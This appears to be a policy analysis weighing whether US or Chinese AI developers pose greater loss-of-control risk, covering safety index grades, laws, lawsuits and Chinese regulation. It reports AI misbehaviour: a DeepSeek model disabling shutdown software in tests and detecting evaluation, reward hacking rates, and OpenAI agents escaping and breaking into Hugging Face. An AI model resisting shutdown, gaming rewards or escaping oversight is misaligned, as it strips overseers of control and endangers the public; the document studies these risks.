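American models resist misuse better than Chinese ones, at least in the versions most people can get. But resistance to misuse may not be a good measure of the risk of losing control of an AI. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* notes that companies' frameworks treat misuse by customers, misalignment and theft of a model's weights as different risks. A filter that blocks a customer's request for a virus does nothing to stop an AI from pursuing its own goals inside the developer's data centre.

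Some of the skills used to prevent misuse also help keep AI systems under control. A company that can detect misuse may find it easier to monitor its own agents, and an agent that ignores hidden instructions is easier to keep on its task. A company that works to reduce one danger may also work to reduce others. But Concordia reported in May 2026 that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that protection against existential risks was the weakest category across the industry. They gave companies credit for interpretability research and for monitoring models' reasoning, but thought these measures would not be enough to control a sufficiently capable system.

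Fangcun AI, a Beijing group that says it took no money from DeepSeek, ran 34 evaluations on DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash in October 2026. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* reports that, after being warned that shutdown was imminent, the model disabled the software meant to shut it down in 39 per cent of tests. When the testers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown, the figure fell to 2 per cent. The model did better than earlier DeepSeek versions in several tests, but it often seemed to detect that it was being tested. The published figures include no American model under the same conditions, so they can't show which country's developers are ahead.

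Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their list of risks because they see no substantial evidence that publishing a model's weights makes that risk worse. This is fair for present models, which people can still stop, but it may not hold for a model that can do AI research by itself. Publishing such a model's weights would help rivals as much as theft would, and it would help all of them, including the least careful. Alibaba's decision to keep its more powerful model closed suggests that Chinese companies won't necessarily publish the weights of a model that capable.

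The evidence would therefore justify a somewhat lower risk estimate for the most careful American developers, mainly because more outsiders can examine their work. One of the worked examples assumed that China's risk is twice as high, which the evidence would not support. Supporting that assumption would require matched tests of how well each country's developers can contain and shut down their own most capable models, including unreleased ones.

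## Whether the developer matters more than the country

In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic postponed training its next model while Google kept releasing new ones. Both companies are American, so no one could have predicted how willing the leading company was to wait just from knowing it was American.

The company that develops a model chooses the training data, decides which warnings to act on and guards the finished weights. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades developers twice a year, describes how much American companies differ in how they handle these responsibilities. Anthropic has an officer who is responsible for its safety framework. OpenAI has a Safety Advisory Group, but the company's leaders can override it. At Google DeepMind, it is unclear who, apart from the top executives, could stop a release. xAI has not settled who would make that decision.

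The average risk across such companies may not match the risk at any one of them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that five American developers are equally likely to be first. Three are careful and have a 20 per cent risk of losing control, and two are careless and have a 50 per cent risk, so the American average is 32 per cent. If the risk from a Chinese developer is 40 per cent, moving the lead from China to an American developer picked at random lowers the risk by 8 percentage points. Moving it from a careless American developer to a careful one lowers the risk by 30 points. The two careless American developers would also be more dangerous than the Chinese one.

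*AISN #85*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, describes a related debate between people who want to persuade developers to stop advancing AI and people who want to make sure the most responsible developers are ahead. The second plan is much like the US-first view, with a company in place of the country. It has similar weaknesses, since somebody has to identify the most responsible developer, and that developer has to stay both responsible and ahead.

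### How the index grades companies

Seven independent reviewers graded nine companies for the July 2026 edition, using evidence from the institute's staff on 37 indicators. The indicators cover six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance, and information sharing. They include whether outsiders test a model before release and whether staff can safely report problems. The reviewers included the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the governance researcher Robert Trager of Oxford, and Yi Zeng, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing.

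Each reviewer graded only the domains within their expertise and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute converted the letter grades to numbers, from 0 for an F to 4.3 for an A+, then averaged the reviewers' grades in each domain and averaged the six domains. Existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI at least as capable as humans, therefore counts for a sixth of the total. So does information sharing, where one indicator is whether the company answered the institute's own survey.

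The table also includes overall scores from the Future of Life Institute's previous *AI Safety Index* (2025). The two right-hand columns are from July 2026.

| Company | Country | December 2025 | July 2026 | Existential safety | Current harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | 2.67 (C+) | 2.66 (C+) | D+ | B- |
| OpenAI | United States | 2.31 (C+) | 2.28 (C) | D+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | United States | 2.08 (C) | 2.01 (C) | D | C |
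| Meta | United States | 1.10 (D) | 1.32 (D+) | F | D- |
| Z.ai | China | 1.12 (D) | 0.88 (D-) | F | C- |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | 0.98 (D-) | 0.87 (D-) | F | C- |
| xAI | United States | 1.17 (D) | 0.65 (F) | F | F |
| DeepSeek | China | 1.02 (D) | 0.47 (F) | F | D- |
| Mistral | France | Not graded | 0.33 (F) | F | F |

### The spread within and between countries

In July the American companies averaged 1.78 and the Chinese companies 0.74, a gap of 1.04 points. The best and worst American companies were 2.01 points apart, almost twice that gap, and no American company was within 0.2 points of the American average. The best and worst of the three Chinese companies were only 0.41 points apart.

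A company's nationality still helps predict its score. The American company scores higher in 13 of the 15 possible pairings of an American company with a Chinese one. About 43 per cent of the variation in the eight companies' scores is between the two countries, and 57 per cent is within them. The overlap between the countries depends entirely on xAI. Without it, the lowest American score would be Meta's 1.32, above Z.ai's 0.88.

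Seven months earlier, Z.ai had scored slightly higher than Meta. Meta then improved, while xAI lost almost half its score. Part of xAI's fall may come from two indicators, on serious incidents and military use, that the institute added to the current harms domain. The reviewers gave xAI a failing grade in that domain and criticised it over reports that people had used its Grok model to generate sexual abuse images of children on a large scale. This is a serious failure, but it is weak evidence about loss of control. Without the current harms domain, xAI, Z.ai and Alibaba would have roughly equal scores.

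Existential safety is the domain closest to loss of control. Two American companies, Meta and xAI, failed it, as did all three Chinese companies. The reviewers rated three other American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, higher only because of their research and their support for outside researchers, and found that even they had "no explicit safety strategy".

Tests of models' behaviour show an even wider spread. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes results that the start-up Gray Swan published in December 2026. Across 25 scenarios, the reward hacking rate was 0.8 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9 per cent for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Open-weight models from the Chinese companies Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst, as were those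 from the American company Nvidia.

Google's two Gemini 4 models, however, were the best at resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material they read. Attackers succeeded against them no more than 2.5 per cent of the time, compared with 94.3 per cent for an Nvidia model. Even a company's average is therefore hard to interpret, because one of its models can do very well on one danger while another does badly on a different one.

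### What the grades leave out

The index covers only three Chinese companies. Moonshot, which had the best Chinese model in November 2026, has no grade, and neither do Tencent and ByteDance. The grades therefore can't show how China's leading developer compares with the American ones.

The reviewers worked mainly from public documents and had to assume that official reports were true. They could not assess how much companies spend on protecting their weights, because companies rarely disclose it. This is a serious omission. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, calls it "entirely possible" that the Chinese government is already stealing weights from American companies. That is a guess, but if it is true, a high grade for published policies is weak evidence of who could end up running the model.

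Relying on public documents also favours companies that publish what English-speaking reviewers expect to read. Some indicators reward companies for reporting to the G7, to which China does not belong, or for signing a European code of practice. Chinese companies must submit algorithm filings and security assessments to regulators, but outsiders may never see them. To reduce this bias, the Future of Life Institute gave its reviewers a summary of Chinese rules. The summary said that Chinese companies may make fewer voluntary promises partly because their regulators expect different things. The summary probably helped, but it couldn't supply the missing documents.

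The open-weight developer Mistral had another complaint, that the index's framework did not suit its approach to developing models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. The three Chinese companies, also open-weight developers, could say the same, although publishing weights makes some safeguards impossible.

The index is also out of date. The Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence for it on 3 June 2026, before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, before Anthropic delayed its next model and before Tencent and Z.ai published new safety documents. In early December the institute still listed the July edition as its latest.

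### If the weakest American developer led

The reviewers found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team. xAI had no data on whether its models could do AI research, the ability that matters most for an intelligence explosion, and its procedures didn't connect dangerous test results to release decisions. Z.ai had no published safety framework at the time, but the reviewers credited it with some safety research and some protection against threats from AI that it used internally. This evidence gives no reason to think that humans would be more likely to keep control if xAI built the first superintelligence than if Z.ai did.

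If xAI were the leading American developer and were less careful than its foreign rivals, the claim that American developers are more careful would fail. The claim that a lead gives time for safety would also be weaker, because a lead helps only if the developer uses it for safety work. The claims about American institutions and American control rest on other evidence. Someone could still want the United States to be first, but not because an American win would make losing control of the AI less likely, unless the government could make xAI more careful.

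Supporters can reply that xAI is unlikely to be first. A better average would weight each company by its chance of winning, and the companies with the best grades also have some of the most capable models. With invented odds of 40 per cent each for Anthropic and OpenAI, 10 per cent for Google, and 5 per cent each for Meta and xAI, the weighted American score would be 2.28 instead of 1.78, so the simple average would understate the American advantage. But a policy that helped every American developer equally would not help the careful ones stay ahead of the others.

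Some people dispute that the company with the best grade is careful. The day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026, a statement accused it of racing towards superintelligence while cultivating an image as a responsible developer. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #86* says that more than 1,000 people have signed the statement, including Nobel laureates. The newsletter also claims that many AI safety organisations avoid criticising Anthropic because its leaders fund them. The center led the campaign, so its account is not neutral, but if it is right about the funding, impartial judges of Anthropic would be harder to find.

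### What companies in one country share

Laws apply to a whole country, or at least to more than one company. In November, four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX together over the danger of losing control of AI. If the groups won, all five companies might face the same restrictions, however careful each one had been.

Companies also rely on the state to deal with spies. Hashim and Irwin's *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (2026) reports that OpenAI discovered an alleged spy in October and that the FBI then arrested him. A developer's access to suppliers also depends partly on its country, since every Chinese developer faces the same American restrictions on chips.

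Talent moves between companies more easily than between countries. In *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, an online discussion, one commenter argues that China has far fewer people thinking about the safety of superintelligence, and asks whether anyone at a Chinese developer has resigned over safety, as people at OpenAI have. Such people can spread good practice between American companies. But xAI can hire from the same pool, and its grade shows that access to experts isn't enough.

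These shared conditions may explain why the Chinese scores are so close together. The Future of Life Institute says that the ratings of Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek largely reflect Chinese regulation rather than safety leadership by the companies. If so, it is reasonable to generalize about safety practice among Chinese companies, but not among American ones, which have made very different choices under much the same laws.

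### Races between companies in one country

Competition can also make careful developers less careful. The reviewers found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, had weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally. Some of the new policies allow weaker precautions if competitors don't take similar ones, so the least careful serious competitor can lower the standard for everyone.

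Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* repeats a critic's list of Anthropic's retreats, which includes the company's comment that "you can't do safety from second place". Advocates of an American lead make the same argument about a country, and each of Anthropic's competitors could make it about itself. Amodei answered with a list of Anthropic's costly choices, such as delaying the Mythos model and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Both lists can be accurate, since a company may give up revenue for safety and still refuse to fall behind.

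A race among domestic developers can be dangerous even if the foreign rival is far behind. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, more teams usually mean more risk, so a country with five leading developers could face a dangerous race with no foreign competitor. If competition pushes the careful companies to cut corners on safety near the end of the race, earlier safety grades will exaggerate how much it matters which company wins.

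### When a government takes over

A government could end the race between its own companies by taking over the leading ones or merging their projects. Aschenbrenner expected the American government to run such a project before superintelligence arrived. So far, it has intervened mainly by restricting releases. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend its Fable 5 model within days of launch. OpenAI later limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to trusted partners at the government's request (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #77*). In both cases the company still trained and owned the model.

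After a merger, officials could choose the managers, set the security rules and decide when to pause, so separate grades for Anthropic and xAI would be a poor guide to a project that employed people from both. With no American competitor to overtake it, the project could wait longer. But a secret project might publish no system cards and allow no independent testing, and outside scrutiny is the main reason to think the most careful American developers are somewhat safer than Chinese ones. The project might also alarm China's government more than a commercial one would.

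A late takeover would change less. If officials stepped in when a model was already close to superintelligence, they would inherit a system the company had already trained, with whatever goals it had picked up. They could guard it better and stop further training, but they might have no way to tell whether the company had made it safe.

### Which questions need which unit

Whether an AI has the goals its developers intended depends on how particular engineers trained and tested it, so the developer matters more than the country for that question. The same is true of who would notice an AI escaping, or delay a model without being ordered to. The country matters more for whether anyone could force a reckless company to stop, how well the government can protect developers from foreign spies, and how careful a project would be after a government took it over. It usually also matters more for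 who would direct a controlled superintelligence, unless a company kept the government from controlling its system.

An American lead therefore makes loss of control less likely only if the leading developer is careful or the government can compel it to be.

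## Whether American institutions constrain frontier developers

If the leading American developer were careless, somebody outside the company would have to restrain it. An institution can do that only if it can learn of a danger inside the company, has the legal power to stop the work and not just report on it, and would use that power in time.

Seeing inside the company matters because a model can be dangerous before its developer sells it. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 ran on experimental models that OpenAI had not released. A rule that applies only when a model goes on sale would not have covered those models.

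### The White House and federal agencies

The federal government can act quickly, as it did when it suspended Anthropic's Fable 5 model in June 2026 and later asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. But neither step stopped a company from training a model or using it internally.

Outsiders can't easily tell what rules officials follow in such cases. That June, President Trump ordered a voluntary system for reviewing frontier models before release, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that the administration has kept its framework for these reviews private. A *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the White House to publish it, arguing that a democracy needs public oversight of the reviewers too. Without it, outsiders can't check whether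 officials would block a model because it was dangerous or because they disliked the company.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is public but weak. Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page document on 29 September 2026. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* describes four layers of checks. Each company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during both training and deployment. An internal team should check that the monitoring works, an outside auditor should check the monitoring again, and a committee of independent board members should make sure the company fixes any problems.

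On paper, the accord covers unreleased models. But it is voluntary, has no penalties and names no agency to supervise it. It also doesn't specify who the auditors are or what they should test. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Five days later he announced a Super Intelligence Force of senior officials, which has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities. According to El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?*, nothing the government had released by then gave the group a role in enforcing the accord.

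The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has more legal power. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has opened an investigation into possible unfair or deceptive practices at several leading AI companies. The law firm Baker Botts, in *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), expects the FTC to compel executives to testify and companies to hand over documents, which could reveal a good deal about what happens inside the companies. But consumer law mostly deals with companies that have already misled or harmed people. Ferguson has also warned companies against using safety fears to lobby for rules that keep out competitors.

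Congress can also demand evidence. Axios reported in September that Senator Josh Hawley had opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. A Senate committee can embarrass a company and lay the groundwork for a law, but it cannot order anyone to shut down a model.

### Bills that would give Washington more power

Congress has not passed a comprehensive AI law. Members of both parties introduced two relevant bills in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026.

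The FRONTIER Act would require developers to publish information about their models, manage catastrophic risks, submit to independent audits and report serious incidents, with duties that depend on the developer's size (summarised in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). It covers only developers that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. One of its authors, the Democrat Lori Trahan, is rewriting it. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that her version would add audits and disclosure for AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement. These requirements would cover the internal work that matters most for an intelligence explosion. Her Republican co-author has not yet agreed to the changes.

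The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a system, with fines of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. Companies would have to report incidents within 15 days. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) explains that the bill covers a system only if its training cost more than $100 million in computing, the company offers it to others, and it earned the company at least $500 million in the previous year. The bill also excludes incidents during structured testing.

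The bill was introduced two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, but it would probably not have applied to that case, which began inside a test and involved an unreleased model. The bill would not cover a company that kept a superintelligence for its own use. Even a company that sold one might not be covered for the first year, because the system would have no earlier revenue.

### State laws and the attempts to override them

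States have gone further than Congress. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are similar laws that put their heaviest duties on the same few companies.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Developers with the heaviest duties | Those that train models with more than 10^26 operations and earn more than $500 million a year | The same |
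| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours |
| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The company may not punish employees who report serious dangers, and it must describe how it protects the weights of unreleased models. It must also regularly send the state summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. The law lets the state collect information about what happens inside the company, but it does not give any official the power to stop a model.

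Illinois legislators passed a third law, SB 315, in early 2026. Amodei, whose company supported all three, calls them transparency laws and now considers transparency insufficient. He wants binding rules instead, under which independent testers would examine powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the others.

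California's SB 53 did not cover the Hugging Face break-in, as Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. One likely reason is that the law counts losing control of a model as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 after vetoing a broader bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers, before training a model, to be able to shut it down completely. In August OpenAI itself asked California to require monitoring of models during training and evaluation, according to Chen (2026) in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

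Companies may also fail to obey existing law. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, claims that OpenAI released its Astra models without publishing risk assessments it had promised, including one on loss of control (Forlini, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, 2026). If the group is right, the maximum penalty for each violation would be a fine that OpenAI could easily pay.

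Republicans in Washington have tried to override state AI laws without first passing a federal one. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December Trump signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and withheld some broadband money from states with "onerous" ones (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, argues that only Congress can override state law.

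Federal pressure may weaken state AI laws even if EPIC is right that no president or agency can erase them. Colorado replaced its AI law with a weaker one in May 2026, before any court had ruled on lawsuits by xAI and the Justice Department (Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026)). Colorado's original law was mainly about discrimination. A Utah bill was more relevant to loss of control, since it would have made large frontier developers publish safety plans and report incidents. The White House told the state senate's leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which died in that chamber (Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026)). The bill's Republican author, Doug Fiefia, then beat a sitting senator in a primary and plans to reintroduce it.

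Industry groups reply that companies need a single national standard. Matt Schruers, who leads one of these groups, said that conflicting state rules burden small businesses most (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). This is a good argument for passing a federal law, but a poor one for removing state laws before a federal law exists. It is also a weak argument against SB 53, whose main duties fall on very large companies.

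### California's case against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI deliberately left safeguards off the models it was training and testing, and that it missed signs in the weeks before the break-in that agents had escaped. OpenAI had told Bonta's office that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). An OpenAI spokesman said the lawsuit appeared to single out the company for a problem that every major AI developer has found (Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026)).

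Bonta's two claims use general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. States have used nuisance law against makers of lead paint and opioids, so a state can act against a new danger before its legislature passes a law on it. The fines he seeks are small, at $2,500 per violation for each defendant. If a court counted 80 violations against each of the two named defendants, they would owe $400,000 in total. But he also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, and wants a judge to order changes in how the company works. Such an order could control OpenAI's internal practices in ways that SB 53 cannot.

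The case has moved slowly compared with the American lead over China in AI, which is perhaps four to eight months. Bonta announced an investigation and served a subpoena in September, two months after the break-in, and sued two months after that. His office said that OpenAI had still not answered its detailed questions (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). A trial and appeals could take years. Meanwhile, Newsom has signed two bills to strengthen AI safeguards and ordered research into a "kill switch" for rogue agents (CBS News, *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*).

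### Employees, the press and voters

Outside pressure sometimes changes a developer's conduct without a new law. In May 2025 OpenAI dropped a plan to free its business from the control of its nonprofit parent. A group that included former employees had opposed the plan in an open letter. OpenAI said it made the decision after hearing from civic leaders and talking with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. When the attorneys general accepted a revised structure that October, OpenAI agreed that a safety committee at the nonprofit could halt the release of a model. The attorneys general had unusual influence because they could have gone to court to block the restructuring, whereas a company doesn't need their consent just to train its next model.

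Lawsuits can also have an effect before a court rules. In August 2025 the parents of a teenager who had killed himself after long conversations with ChatGPT sued OpenAI, and the company introduced parental controls the next month. At least eight states have since sued over harm to ChatGPT's users. These cases are easier to bring than one about a superintelligence that nobody has built, because they have identifiable victims, but it would be too late to sue after a loss of control.

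Whistleblowers could tell officials about dangers in unreleased models, and SB 53 gives them some protection, but they can only report what they know. If OpenAI missed the warning signs before the July break-in, as Bonta alleges, its employees may have had nothing to report.

Press investigations have had some effect on the chip industry. After newspapers reported how restricted chips might be reaching China, Nvidia, the leading AI chipmaker, announced new checks on the chips' location before its chief executive was due to testify in Congress. But the public statement against Anthropic in November did not stop the company from selling its shares the next day.

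Elections are a slower constraint on developers but could matter more. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026. Lau and colleagues report that more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. Some may have been thinking of electricity bills, though. Democrats have signalled that they will investigate how AI companies disclose safety incidents.

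A new law would be harder to get, because Trump has ruled out federal AI regulation and could veto a bill. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each house. On the reported results, if every member voted, the Democrats would need about 31 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate. Republicans will sometimes vote against the technology industry, as they did in the Senate's 99 to 1 vote to keep state AI laws, but overriding their own president would be a bigger step.

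### Whether safety rules would cost the lead

Opponents of regulation often say that it would let China catch up. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, tried to estimate the cost of laws such as SB 53 and the RAISE Act. He estimated that METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that test models for dangerous abilities, spend about $5 million and $15 million a year. He allowed $25 million for a company to do similar work, about a thousandth of the cost of training a model such as GPT-6, which he put at $25 billion or more. People at AI companies told him that staff time, complexity and delay would raise the cost of compliance to about 1 per cent of the cost of training. He added another 1 per cent for likely further demands, such as outside audits. With both added, an American developer that could have trained a model ten times as large as China's best could train one about 9.8 times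 as large.

The blogger Rohit Krishnan agrees with much of this but thinks safety work slows companies down far more. In Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, he argues that it makes everybody else at a company slower, so it can't be treated as a separate budget item. About 2,000 of Facebook's 80,000 employees work in its legal department, yet he thinks they hold the business back by much more than 2.5 per cent. Rules may also put off talented young engineers, and rules tend to grow, as financial regulation did after 2008. Krishnan is most worried about a close race in which AI improves itself, because each month of delay would matter.

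If each doubling of computing power saves a little over three months, as the Institute for Progress's figures imply, losing 2 per cent of their computing power would set American developers back about three days, and losing even 20 per cent would set them back only about a month. Krishnan's objection concerns speed, however, and if the rules made developers work 10 per cent more slowly, they would lose more than a month every year. Neither writer has measured how much the rules slow developers down. Anthropic supported SB 53 and OpenAI asked California to strengthen it, which suggests that both companies find its requirements bearable.

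Alexander also argues that safety rules might help the United States stay ahead. SB 53 makes companies explain how they protect unreleased weights, and measures that stop an AI from escaping also keep spies out. Krishnan replies that companies already guard their weights because these are so valuable, and that Chinese progress does not seem to depend on stealing them. The copying campaigns that American companies reported in 2026 show that Chinese developers gain from access to American models, but those campaigns used customer accounts, so better protection for weights would not stop them.

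Alexander's estimate is low largely because the laws he considered only require companies to test and disclose. His calculation doesn't cover an official ordering a company to stop. The wait of 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require could delay a company by far more than three days. Supporters of the US-first view therefore can't use the 1 to 2 per cent figure to show that strong constraints would be a small burden, and opponents can't use the burden of strong constraints as an argument against SB 53.

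### The gap between power and use

American institutions could constrain developers much more than they have so far. Officials have intervened in releases, and the attorneys general of two states influenced how OpenAI governs itself. But there appears to be no public case of a court, legislature or agency forcing an American developer to stop training a model or using one internally. The long pauses at Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026 were the companies' own decisions.

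The most serious weakness is in detecting dangers, because officials depend on what developers report, and OpenAI did not know what its own agents were doing. A regulator's power to shut down a system would help little if nobody noticed the danger in time. Embedded evaluators and required monitoring of models in training would address this more directly than larger fines would.

The president holds most of the power to act quickly, and his administration has suspended one model but has also opposed binding rules and fought state laws. How well the federal government would constrain a reckless company therefore depends heavily on who is president. Courts and state officials are more independent of him, but they work over months and years, and an intelligence explosion might be over sooner.

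This evidence justifies at most a small reduction in the estimated risk of an American developer losing control of its AI. A court order changing how OpenAI tests its models, or a federal law covering models in training, would justify a larger one. Whether a lower estimate would favour the United States over China also depends on how much the Chinese state can constrain its developers.

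## Whether the Chinese state would stop a dangerous system

The political scientist Victor Shih thinks the Chinese Communist Party has a strong reason to stop any AI it cannot control, because it puts keeping power ahead of growth and even public health. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2025, in *Xi Jinping’s paranoid approach to AGI, debt crisis, & Politburo politics*, that party leaders fear somebody, abroad or in their own ranks, will use AI to take power from them, so they want a way to shut everything down. In Shih's paraphrase, Ding Xuexiang, the member of the party's top committee who oversees technology, said at Davos that China can't go all out on AI without knowing what the brakes are.

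Shih expects officials to pick people in every agency and company using AI who can slow or stop it. He is "all but certain" that DeepSeek already has such a person or team, because every major Chinese internet company does.

Shih's argument applies even if the Chinese government cares only about its own survival, because it would still want to prevent a superintelligence from taking over China and ending party rule. But when Patel asked what would make the people at DeepSeek shut down an AI, Shih's example was one producing material about Falun Gong, a banned spiritual movement, faster than the censors could handle. Taking a chatbot offline would solve that problem, but it might do nothing about an AI that had already copied itself to computers elsewhere.

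The party's published fears are also mostly about people misusing AI. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, described six threats from the technology, none of which was an AI escaping human control. The first was that "hostile forces" would use it to spread political rumours (Martin 2026, *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*). The Chinese-language newspaper World Journal lists the others as cyberattacks, spying, foreign domination of the technology, strain on the way China governs society, and changes in warfare.

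Even if Chinese officials wanted to stop a dangerous system, they would, like American officials, have to find out about the danger, have the power to stop the work, and use that power in time. Their chance of success is roughly the product of these three chances. To use invented numbers, if a government had a 30 per cent chance of finding out and a 95 per cent chance of having the power to act, it would stop fewer than three dangerous systems in ten, even if it always acted in time.

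### What Chinese rules cover

Before releasing a model to the public, a Chinese developer must run a set of tests, send the results to the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, and let officials try the model. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, describes the process in ChinaTalk's *China’s Mythos Moment*. Companies have not had to hand over a model's weights. They spend the overwhelming majority of their testing time on political content and social issues. When Sheehan spoke, in 2026, the required tests did not cover cyberattacks.

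That was beginning to change. As part of a campaign to clean up AI applications, the regulator made MiniMax add safeguards against generating malicious code. Sheehan expects officials to add cyber tests to the existing process. If a Chinese company suddenly built a model as good at hacking as Anthropic's Mythos, he thinks officials would give it first to the government and operators of critical infrastructure, so they could fix their security weaknesses before everyone else got it.

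Other measures address AI's effects on users and workers. Social media apps must label AI-generated content. Rules on human-like AI services, such as companion chatbots, took effect in July 2026. Chinese courts have ruled against employers who dismissed workers because AI could do their jobs, and the government has publicised the rulings.

| Measure | What it does | Mainly deals with |
|---|---|---|
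| Testing and registration before release | Lets officials examine a model and delay its launch | Speech, and recently some cyber misuse |
| Labels on AI-generated content | Tell users what an AI made | Speech and deception |
| Rules on human-like AI services | Restrict how chatbots imitate people and relationships | Users' wellbeing and social order |
| Court rulings on replaced workers | Make it harder to dismiss people because of AI | Jobs and social order |
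| People inside companies who can halt a service | Allow a shutdown without waiting for a court | Speech so far, but perhaps loss of control too |

The first and last measures could do the most to prevent a loss of control, if officials used them for that purpose. Like several American laws, testing before release would miss a dangerous model that its developer never released. China's 2023 rules on generative AI do not apply to systems that a developer keeps from the public. The people inside companies could watch such systems only if they knew what to look for.

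The Bulgarian news site Vesti, citing Newsweek, reports that Beijing is also developing rules to prevent a loss of human control. Such rules would matter more for this question than any of the measures on speech, especially if they applied to training.

The state has the power to stop a company. In November 2020, regulators halted the share sale of Ant Group, the financial company founded by Jack Ma, two days before trading was due to start. They have not yet done anything comparable to an AI developer, and there appears to be no public case of officials ordering one to abandon a training run. But few people doubt that a Chinese developer would obey such an order, whereas an American company could challenge one in court.

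Much depends on President Xi Jinping. According to Shih, senior officials once had some freedom in their own fields, but now have to follow any preference Xi expresses or risk being purged. A single decision by Xi could therefore stop every developer in the country. But if he misjudged the danger, the people around him probably wouldn't argue. Shih is unsure how well Xi understands technology, but thinks that experts have better access to the leadership in China than in the United States, and that they face real questions when they brief it.

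### Whether China is trying to build superintelligence

Officials are more likely to notice a dangerous project if they believe somebody might build a superintelligence. China's main AI policy, the AI Plus plan of August 2025, doesn't suggest that Chinese officials are planning for one. It aims for AI devices, agents and applications to reach 70 per cent of the economy by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030, according to a column in the Russian newspaper *Vedomosti*.

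In *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026), Sheehan says that Xi sees AI as something that helps a huge number of industries, while Americans treat every advance as a sign of how close AGI is. Brian Tse, who runs Concordia AI, says in Hürriyet Daily News' *AI ‘warning shots’ focus Beijing on national security risks* that Beijing regards AI as closer to electricity or the car than to a "god-in-a-box", and expects regulation to keep it manageable. Ó hÉigeartaigh's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence* concludes that American companies are racing to AGI and China is not. Some Chinese scholars doubt that AI lives up even to its current reputation. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) reports Jiang Yuhao's argument that huge investments in AI have done little for productivity outside the technology industry.

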